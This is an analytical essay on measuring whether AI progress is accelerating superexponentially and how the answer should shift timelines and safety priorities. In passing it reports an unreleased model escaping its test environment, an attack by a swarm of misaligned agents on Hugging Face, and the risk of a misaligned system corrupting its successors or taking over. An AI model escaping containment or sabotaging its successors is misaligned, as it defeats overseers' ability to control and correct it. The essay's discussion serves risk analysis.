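The other observations matter because the time horizon could also grow superexponentially without a feedback loop, if the skills needed for week-long tasks carry over to month-long ones.

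### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The best evidence of a feedback loop would come from AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures they could track and suggests that they report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence.

One measure is how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given test score. If AI were speeding up the search for better algorithms, this yearly saving should keep growing. The measure is a good way to separate better research from bigger budgets, since buying more chips doesn't by itself reduce the computing power needed. But a company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which makes the small model look more efficient than it is unless the large model's computing power is counted too. Test questions that leak into the training data can also make a model look more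 efficient than it is.

AI-attributed acceleration is harder to measure. METR's range for how much AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic already extends to a factor of 3, so a later estimate below 3 could reflect a different measurement error rather than a change in pace.

Staff surveys are the easiest way to track this acceleration, but they can easily mislead. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as productive on average. Two months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was fourfold. The later figure was a geometric mean, which may not be comparable with the February average, and the February median was only twofold. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of explosive growth, even though an increase at that rate would amount to about 16-fold a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at about 1.6 times, and Todd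 calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, because research also needs chips. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would make progress less than twice as fast.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than people. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but Epoch AI expects the share to rise anyway as companies train larger models. It would also rise if chips became more expensive. The rental price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year before it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If the number of researchers fell while progress continued, that would be stronger evidence that AI is replacing them, though a company short of money might also cut staff.

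Generation time is the most important of these measures for telling singular growth from other superexponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* relates it to doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per generation)

A loop that takes six months and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes a year and quadruples it. So the doubling time alone can't show whether the loops are getting shorter, which a singularity would require. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their main training and their later reinforcement learning take.

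Release dates are a poor measure of how long models take to build. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after that. But a company with two teams that each need six months to build a model can release one every three months, and adding a third team would shorten the gap to two months without making any model faster to build. A company can also release several improved versions of the same underlying model.

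### Other kinds of work

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, so a feedback loop might transform programming and mathematics while progress in most other work lags. 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest case against very impressive progress by 2030. Engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. If coding takes half of their time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

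The same acceleration would have to appear in messier work to count. Companies' records of their own AI use are the best place to look, if they describe the tasks well enough for outsiders to tell whether those tasks have become harder. So far, the gap between test results and real work at OpenAI seems to be growing, which is evidence against a general acceleration.

Steady progress in AI can look explosive. An AI agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of completing a 20-step task, such as finding and booking a suitable hotel. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To users, the agent's change from almost useless to useful may feel like a sudden leap, even if its error rate fell at a constant rate. We should therefore expect AI to start working abruptly in one profession after another even if progress is only exponential. The test requires measuring how fast AI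 is improving within each profession.

### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests in 2021 for whether the economy is approaching a singularity. They are based on the idea that machines might replace workers so completely that output would depend only on how many machines there are. People would invest part of the output in more machines, which would produce more output. If the machines also kept getting better, economic growth would keep speeding up.

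Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the signs that Nordhaus looked for:

- capital (machines, buildings and software) can easily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
- a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital
- the stock of capital is growing faster than output
- computers and software make up a rising share of capital
- official statistics are missing more and more productivity growth

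Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near, because productivity growth had been slowing and capital's share of income was rising so slowly that it would take about a century to approach 100%. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that his tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and depend on strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy.

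At least two of the tests could give the wrong answer. Nordhaus's model needs capital to replace labour easily, but *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that grows without limit in finite time even if capital doesn't replace labour easily. In this model, machines generate data as they work, and the data makes the machines better. More machines and more data together produce runaway growth, though neither would be enough alone. The test of capital against output could mislead because the stock of capital could grow faster than output at the start of a transformation and more slowly afterwards. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects that machines might multiply first and raise output only later.

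The lab has dropped both of these tests, along with the one for missing productivity, which is too hard to measure regularly. It keeps the other three and adds new indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. For each indicator, it simulates what would have happened if the 2010 level had persisted. An actual value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 80% counts as mild evidence.

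| Evidence in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; two measures of productivity growth; capital's share of the value of electronics, and its highest share for any industry; energy use |

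The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Half of the 12 indicators are above neutral and two are strong, but these counts overstate the evidence. Even if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would count as strong. Both strong indicators were also rising long before modern AI, and comparing them with their 2010 levels makes any long upward trend count as evidence.

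The neutral indicators matter more for the test, because a singularity would accelerate growth in output and productivity. If these indicators moved into the strong category and kept rising for two years, that would be hard to explain without AI. But a construction boom could also raise output for a while. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an estimate that the five largest builders of data centres will invest $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, up from about $380 billion in 2025. Building a data centre adds to economic output even if nobody uses it. Rising productivity in industries that don't build data centres would be much better evidence.

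According to the same brief, investment on this scale would make sense if average economic growth were about to rise from 2% to 7%. AI companies therefore seem to expect such a rise, but they may be wrong.

### AI revenue as an early signal

AI companies' revenue responds to better AI much sooner than the whole economy does, and customers have little reason to pay for progress that isn't real. Revenue growth at the leading companies has looked superexponential. According to 80,000 Hours, their revenue grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026.

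The quarterly figures are less clear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter figures for both companies, and Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* adds OpenAI's second-quarter growth. The last row follows only roughly from the others because the two companies have counted revenue differently.

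| Company | Growth in second quarter of 2026 | Growth in third quarter | Revenue in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 140% | About 47% | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | 18% | About 50% | $10 billion |
| Both together | About 75% | About 48% | $27 billion |

OpenAI's revenue growth accelerated sharply in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed sharply, so tracking either company alone would have given a misleading picture of their combined growth, which slowed. OpenAI then almost stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

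In the spring, Todd suggested watching whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI, or slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Growth of 47% a quarter is 4.7-fold a year, so Anthropic seems to have slowed. This supports the view that the earlier rise in the combined rate came largely from Anthropic winning market share. But one quarter is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have had too few chips to serve all its customers. Price cuts at OpenAI also make revenue harder to interpret, since they can reduce it even when people use AI more.

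A better signal would be the whole industry's revenue growing at a faster rate in 2027 than in 2026, and faster again in 2028. There isn't much time to look for it, because revenue growth has to slow by around 2030 unless the economy itself takes off. The leading companies now have about $100 billion a year in revenue and the world economy produces about $100 trillion, so at 5.5-fold growth a year, revenue would match the present world economy in about four years. A slowdown around 2030 would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI was still accelerating.

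### What no amount of data can settle

Even if observers could measure all of this perfectly, they couldn't prove that growth was singular. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, and Ord points out that slow growth in one part of it can be made up by faster growth in another. One of the equations in the paper is

dA/dt = e^A

Suppose A starts at 0.1. Its growth rate falls by three quarters as A rises to 1, and starts to rise only after that. The fall takes up almost 60% of the time before A becomes infinite, so anyone who measured A for only the first half of that time would see its growth rate fall throughout.

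The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. For decades, world population kept up with a curve that reached infinity in November 2026.

Ord thinks measurement can still help. If each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to sustain the loop, that is some evidence that an explosion is under way, while a speedup too small to sustain it is some evidence against one. It also helps to know whether the loop is getting stronger and how far generation times could still fall. But the long-run outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and the measurements are rough. Current estimates of r, the return to software research, lie on both sides of 1, so more precise versions of the same estimates might still leave the question open.

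Observations are a stronger test of a forecast that specifies a particular curve. A forecast that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last implies a date by which the doubling time will have halved, and it is wrong if that doesn't happen. A forecast that progress will eventually become superexponential can't be proved wrong by 2030, because it gives no date.

Observers could also detect a dangerous acceleration without knowing what kind of growth it was. If doubling times fell to two months on several measures, capability on those measures would be growing 64-fold a year. Governments and safety researchers would face much the same problem whether the curve was singular, superexponential or about to become a faster exponential.

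## What its absence would do to timelines

If AI's doubling times have not shrunk by the end of 2030, people who expected very capable AI soon would have to decide how far to move their predicted dates. That would depend on why progress did not accelerate.

### Four kinds of absence

Capability might still be growing exponentially in 2030. That would rule out the steeper superexponential forecasts, but forecasts that extend the recent trend would be on schedule, so anyone who relied on them would have no reason to change their dates. If growth in chips and hiring had slowed by then, continued exponential growth in capability would suggest that AI was making up for the slowdown.

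Progress might instead have slowed along with chip supply and hiring. This would be the best evidence for later dates, because AI would have failed to make up for the missing inputs. But if a war had cut the chip supply, the slowdown would be very weak evidence about whether AI could improve itself with a normal supply. 80,000 Hours notes that in February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%. An invasion would probably destroy most of the factories that make leading AI chips, and replacing them could take a couple of years.

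A deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would also be weak evidence, since progress would be slow because people had chosen to slow it.

Lastly, the acceleration might have happened inside companies that didn't disclose it. Outsiders would see an ordinary trend in the public data and could easily conclude, wrongly, that progress hadn't accelerated.

### The calls to pace the frontier

A deliberate slowdown seemed far-fetched until 2026. That June, Anthropic asked AI companies to agree on a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased one escaped its test environment.

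The following month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow the growth of capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

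A delay of that length would make the test unreliable. On the path where each doubling of the time horizon takes 5% less time than the last, the doubling time halves by July 2029. If a slowdown delayed the whole curve by two years, the halving would come in July 2031, and someone checking in December 2030 could wrongly conclude that the forecast had failed.

The steps companies have taken are much smaller. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January,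 and moved staff to security work. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves it about a fifth shorter than it would have been, a difference too small for METR to detect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes an explosion would take six more generations of Claude, so six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough to matter for a test in 2030.

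A compulsory wait would also change the shape of the curve by setting a minimum time between generations. If each generation doubled capability, a 90-day wait would keep the doubling time above three months however good AI became at research. Growth that would have been superexponential might then settle into a faster exponential. Companies could partly compensate by making each generation a bigger improvement, but an observer unaware of the rule would probably still underestimate the feedback loop.

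It is unclear whether governments will impose anything like this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Without a law, each company that slows down risks losing ground to the others. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

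A deliberate slowdown is also more likely if the feedback loop is strong. Anthropic named self-improvement as the trigger for a pause, and Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI was already speeding up its own development. A slowdown would therefore be evidence for the loop, but only mild evidence, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face could prompt a pause even if AI were no help with research.

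### Acceleration that outsiders cannot see

Companies may also keep developing AI at full speed while releasing less of it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to Amodei, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models. If the pause continued, scores for public models would flatten even if unreleased models were improving faster than ever.

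The public record has already been misleading about the acceleration, which looked smaller before METR counted unreleased models. Some key findings behind METR's conclusions about Anthropic are still secret.

OpenAI has offered a partial remedy by promising to publish its models' perplexity over time, and Zvi reports that it has begun to do so. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. But the figures are for base models, before OpenAI trains them to reason and carry out tasks by trial and error. That later stage now uses most of the computing power spent on training, according to 80,000 Hours, so progress there could accelerate without changing these figures.

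A company probably couldn't hide a large acceleration for years. If its AI were improving several times faster than its rivals', it would have strong commercial reasons to sell that AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But a company could easily hide an acceleration for six months, which is a long time if doubling times have fallen to two months.

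### How far to update

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. If L means that AI research will at some point become a self-sustaining loop, and N means that nobody has seen any acceleration by 2030, then

P(L | N) = P(L) × P(N | L) / P(N)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a self-sustaining loop a 50% chance and thinks such a loop would have an 80% chance of producing visible acceleration by 2030. In 100 possible worlds, 50 have a loop, and 10 of those show no acceleration by 2030. The 50 worlds without a loop show none either. So if there is no sign of acceleration by 2030, 10 of the remaining 60 worlds have a loop, and the probability falls from 50% to about 17%.

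If a loop had only a 50% chance of showing, 25 of the 50 worlds with a loop would show no sign of it. The probability of a loop, given no sign of one, would then be 25 out of 75, or about 33%.

The difference comes entirely from how often a real loop would produce no visible acceleration. If a loop has an 80% chance of producing visible acceleration, seeing none is five times as likely without a loop as with one, but only twice as likely if that chance is 50%. The starting probability that a loop exists matters just as much.

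| Probability of a loop beforehand | If a loop had an 80% chance of showing | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 80% | 44% | 67% | 76% |

For a loop to show by 2030, it has to start early enough, nobody can hold it back, and someone has to measure and publish the result. A little extra doubt about each of these lowers the chance of seeing a loop from 80% to about 50%. The total is 80% if each has a 93% chance, given the ones before it, but falls to 51% if each has an 80% chance. After the events of 2026, 80% seems generous for any of them, so 33% looks closer to the right update than 17%.

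The example so far treats every kind of absence alike. In 2030, people will probably know roughly which kind they are seeing, so they can make a better estimate. The next table starts from 50% again and divides the second case, in which a loop has a 50% chance of showing, by kind of absence.

| What people find in 2030 | Chance if there is a loop | Chance if there is not | Probability of a loop afterwards |
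|---|---|---|---|
| Clear acceleration | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Steady exponential growth | 15% | 40% | 27% |
| Slowdown as inputs flatten | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Too little published to tell | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The probability would be 33% for someone who knew only that no acceleration was visible. Knowing the reason as well could put it anywhere from 11% to 67%, and if the reason was a deliberate slowdown, it would be higher than it was at the start. The ordering should stay the same for most reasonable choices of numbers. The zero in the first row is too low, since a very large training run can look like acceleration. Changing it to 10% and lowering the rest of the column to match would raise the overall figure from 33% to about 36%.

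None of these figures is the probability of transformative AI, because it could also arrive on a steady trend. The 80,000 Hours odds, which assume no major pause, give a rough idea of the effect on dates. They are 40% for transformative AI within a few years, 30% for a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the first outcome were ruled out, the other two would be equally likely. The chance of transformative AI before 2036 would then fall from 70% to 50%, a substantial drop that still leaves an early date quite likely.

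### Whether the yearly chance falls after 2030

80,000 Hours argues that the years after 2030 are less promising than the years before, because researchers are most likely to discover powerful AI while the resources they use to look for it are growing fastest. If growth in both chips and the research workforce slows in the 2030s, researchers will explore fewer new possibilities each year.

We can calculate the effect by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 20% chance of producing transformative AI. With computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripling every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and the annual chance is about 19%. If each grew by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold, and the annual chance would be about 8%. Over five years, the total chance would be 66% at the faster rate and 32% at the slower one.

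Efficiency gains would continue after the slowdown. Suppose research effort tripled every year until 2030 and then stayed constant. If the research return r is 1, software efficiency would have been doubling every seven and a half months before 2030. The next doubling would take about 11 months, the one after that 22, and the third 44. These continuing gains are a good reply to anyone who expects a plateau in 2030, but 80,000 Hours also expects a gradual slowdown, and the 8% figure already includes them.

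Another reply is that existing AI would keep spreading through the economy. 80,000 Hours suggests that an AI system whose revenue first reached $10 trillion a year would probably earn several times more once businesses had fully adopted it. AI would also get cheaper: an answer that costs a company $100,000 of AI computation in 2026 might cost $1 in 2028. So the economic effects could keep growing for years after capability slowed, and the revenue could pay for more chips. This is less likely if AI remains poor at messy work, because revenue would stop growing once AI had automated the well-defined tasks. Free models would then catch up with the paid ones, and companies would find it harder to fund the next round of research.

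The most damaging reply is that a steady trend might reach the full automation of AI research after 2030 and start the feedback loop then. According to 80,000 Hours, if an automated coder is close by 2029, it is still likely to arrive in the early 2030s. AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything could follow a year later, or after a slower rise of three to ten years. Thomas Kwa's steady-trend model reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. In the model, going from 90% to 99% multiplies the effect of human researchers tenfold, so much of the speed-up comes at the end.

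If AI could already do almost all AI research by 2030, it would also be less reasonable to assume that every tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to be enough. The next one might have a 50% chance instead of 20%. Even with effective compute growing at the slower rate, the yearly chance would then be about 22%, slightly higher than before the slowdown. How much the chance falls after 2030 therefore depends on how much of the research AI can do by then. Steady growth would be a reason to expect a long wait if people were still doing half of the research, but not if they were doing only 2% of it.

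### Forecasts whose dates keep moving

Sceptics sometimes complain that nothing could prove forecasts like these wrong, because forecasters choose a later date whenever one approaches. Some dates have certainly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks 12 well-known predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four of those as missed. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Altman was only slightly early, since many programmers found coding agents extremely useful by the beginning of 2026.

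But larger collections of forecasts err in the other direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

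| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
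| An unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026, $225 billion a year, was also too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI forecasts are mostly hype, but weaker evidence for superexponential growth. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the new trend, so a forecaster who had extended it would have avoided much of the error without predicting further acceleration.

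Most of these measures also come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Naam finds the opposite error on messier work. At the same success rate, the tasks in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times longer than those AI actually completes inside OpenAI and Google. So forecasters have recently been too cautious about how well AI will do on tests, but may still be too optimistic about how well it will do in jobs.

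In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain and other biological systems, and forecast AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges this about twenty years too late. When Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the model in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043, so in that model AGI arrives about ten years later without recursive self-improvement.

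Forecasters can reasonably change a date in response to new evidence, and the AI Futures Project has moved its medians in both directions, but the old forecasts should still count. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 and another gives 20%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the second forecaster by four to one. The first can choose a new date, but people should trust that date less than they trusted the old one.

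This only works if forecasters say in advance what they expect, and some have. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. 80,000 Hours extends the recent trend and gets AI that in 2028 can do month-long tasks on METR's scale with 80% reliability, and multi-year tasks a year or two later. 80,000 Hours' claim about the falling yearly chance is too loose to be much of a test, because it applies only if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, and AI already does. It would be a real test if it specified what share of the research AI had to do alone.

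The condition that nobody slows down is a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", as Zvi quotes it. Anthropic has already delayed one training run by six weeks and OpenAI has paused for safety work, so in 2029 a forecaster could blame almost any failed forecast on pauses like these. The exception is reasonable, but it needs to be quantified. Forecasters could estimate how many months of delay each pause caused and move the deadline by that much. If pauses had delayed progress by four months in total, the deadline for a forecast of the end of 2027 would move to the end of April 2028, and the forecast would have failed if no company had a Superhuman AI Researcher by then.

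## What its absence would do to priorities

People choose what to work on and fund partly based on when they expect very capable AI. If they pushed back their estimates after 2030, some current work would become less valuable and some neglected work more valuable.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, distinguishes how likely each date is from how much good someone could do if that date turned out to be right, which they call leverage. The value of preparing for a date is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

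Suppose a safety team could do three times as much good if AI automated all AI research by 2028 as it could if that happened later (the numbers here are invented). The team should then prepare for 2028 as long as the chance of automation by that date is above 25%. At 40%, it should plan for 2028 even though a later date is more likely. If the chance fell to 20%, it should switch to planning for a later date.

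Superexponential growth makes early dates for advanced AI more likely. It also shortens the time between AI that can do research and AI far beyond human ability, which limits what anyone could do in between.

### Whether to prepare mainly for early dates

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists several reasons to concentrate on early dates. If AGI comes early, few people will have had time to start working on AI safety, so each one matters more. We also know roughly which companies would build it and how, which makes planning easier. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall may still think most of the risk comes from unusually early dates. And if AGI takes longer than expected, there will be time to make a new plan. Delaney suggests planning for the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, instead of the usual 50%.

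In *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026), Toby Ord argues for work that takes years to have an effect. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, which reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

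Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Resources for AI safety might grow similarly. Taylor and MacAskill say that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

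Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early AI, while people who work on AI safety may prepare too little for late AI. Some commenters on his essay disagree. One, who gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, says that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less often true. Another reports seeing almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment in time if AI comes soon.

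Which dates a person should plan for seems to depend on what they have to offer. Forethought recommends early dates for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, but dates closer to 2035 for funders, because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. Delaney similarly thinks staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they agree on how likely each date is.

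Taylor and MacAskill also ask how good the future would be if people kept control of AI. Taylor estimates that it would be worth 29% more if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. On those estimates, someone would need to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 29% or 54% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case for the 2027 case to be the better target. They warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the figures are too rough to base a career decision on.

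### What would lose and gain priority

On the odds that 80,000 Hours gives, ruling out the fast scenario by 2030 would still leave a 50% chance of transformative AI before 2036. Because 2035 would then be only five years away, the argument for concentrating on early dates would apply again, with later dates. Priorities would change much more if progress had actually slowed. The entries in this table are judgements.

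| Work | If growth is still steady in 2030 | If progress has slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Less urgent, unless AI is already dangerous | Much less urgent |
| Leaving research questions for AI to answer | Harder to justify | Very hard to justify |
| Laws and treaties | More valuable | More valuable |
| Basic research and training new researchers | More valuable | Much more valuable |
| Lost jobs and concentrated power | Much more valuable | More valuable |
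| Security, measurement and fallback plans | Still valuable | Still valuable |

The case for an emergency pause depends heavily on timing. Lifland and colleagues call a pause "incredibly urgent" if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

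If 2030 passed without acceleration, the possibility of an intelligence explosion within months would be a weaker reason to stop AI development, but the ability to stop would still be worth having. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that slowing development would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. That view doesn't depend on a particular date.

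Plans that rely on AI to do alignment research would also suffer. *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly argues that AI strategy has more open questions than researchers can handle, and that AI should eventually supply far more research capacity, which could make much of today's work redundant. It recommends that researchers concentrate on the questions people must answer before then. If that capacity had not arrived by 2030, the postponed questions would have gone unanswered for years, and people would have to take them up.

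Slower progress might make advanced AI more useful for safety research once it arrived. Taylor and MacAskill expect a later arrival to bring a longer period in which AI is about as capable as people and still under human control. During that period, funders could buy as much AI research labour as their budgets allowed, without having to find and train human researchers. It would therefore make sense to save some money for AI labour, but still work on the basic questions before then.

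Treaties would become a higher priority because people need time to devise them as well as negotiate them. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone proposed sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people find such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. He believes a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible.

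With more time, it would also be worth helping to build an AI safety community in China and supporting junior politicians, who might later hold important offices. Forethought lists both among strategies that take a long time to produce results. Building new research fields is another such strategy. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

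These projects would have to suit a world different from today's. Ord thinks that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and double-digit unemployment caused by AI. People who had warned of an explosion in 2027 might also have lost much of their credibility. He recommends being less willing to compromise one's values to please the people who now run the companies and governments.

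Unemployment could become serious even if AI progress stays steady, since AI doesn't need to improve itself to replace workers. Concentration of power would gain priority, even though the risk itself would hardly change. Assuming no AI takeover, Taylor estimates the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources at 24% if full automation comes in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 25% in 2045. A coup in the United States becomes less likely with more time to prepare, but authoritarian control becomes more likely because China has longer to catch up. Work on the problem helps only if people keep control of AI, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if full automation comes later.

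Protecting models from theft matters on any timeline, and Delaney says work on US government policy does too. Zvi rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without the crucial events. Researchers preparing for early dates can provide part of that fallback, because they can move on to other problems later.

### Fast progress without a bend in the curve

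The absence of superexponential growth would not mean that AI was safe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which turns a path A(t) into A(10t) and packs a decade of progress into each year without changing the curve's shape. A capability that had been doubling every four months would double every 12 days, but a test for shrinking doubling times would be negative once the change was complete.

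A law that took two years to pass would take effect after 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ord gives several reasons why such speed is dangerous. AI capabilities may accelerate more than safety research and the public's ability to respond. Each new model may be so much better than the last that nobody can learn from the harm done by models in between. A company a few months ahead might gain an overwhelming lead. One misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt all its successors, though this danger doesn't depend on speed.

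### Why proof would come too late

Governments might prefer to wait until they know which curve AI is on. *Broad timelines* compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't erupt. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events have begun, when only crude responses will still be possible.

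The arithmetic of superexponential growth supports him. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the D/s formula always puts infinity ten times the current doubling time away. When the doubling time has fallen to two months, 20 months remain. METR took about 11 weeks to assess Anthropic, and a law might take a year, which would leave about five months for the law to have any effect. If governments waited until the doubling time had fallen to one month, the curve would reach infinity in ten months, before the law had passed.

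Acting early has drawbacks too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. As a partial solution, he proposed that companies make rough "if-then" commitments about what they will do if AI reaches a certain capability, and keep revising them. This shortens the delay because people agree on the response before they need it, but someone still has to recognise when the condition is met.

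### Anthropic's threshold

The most important existing rule of this kind is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In spring 2025, the company planned to add security if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job or accelerate AI development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

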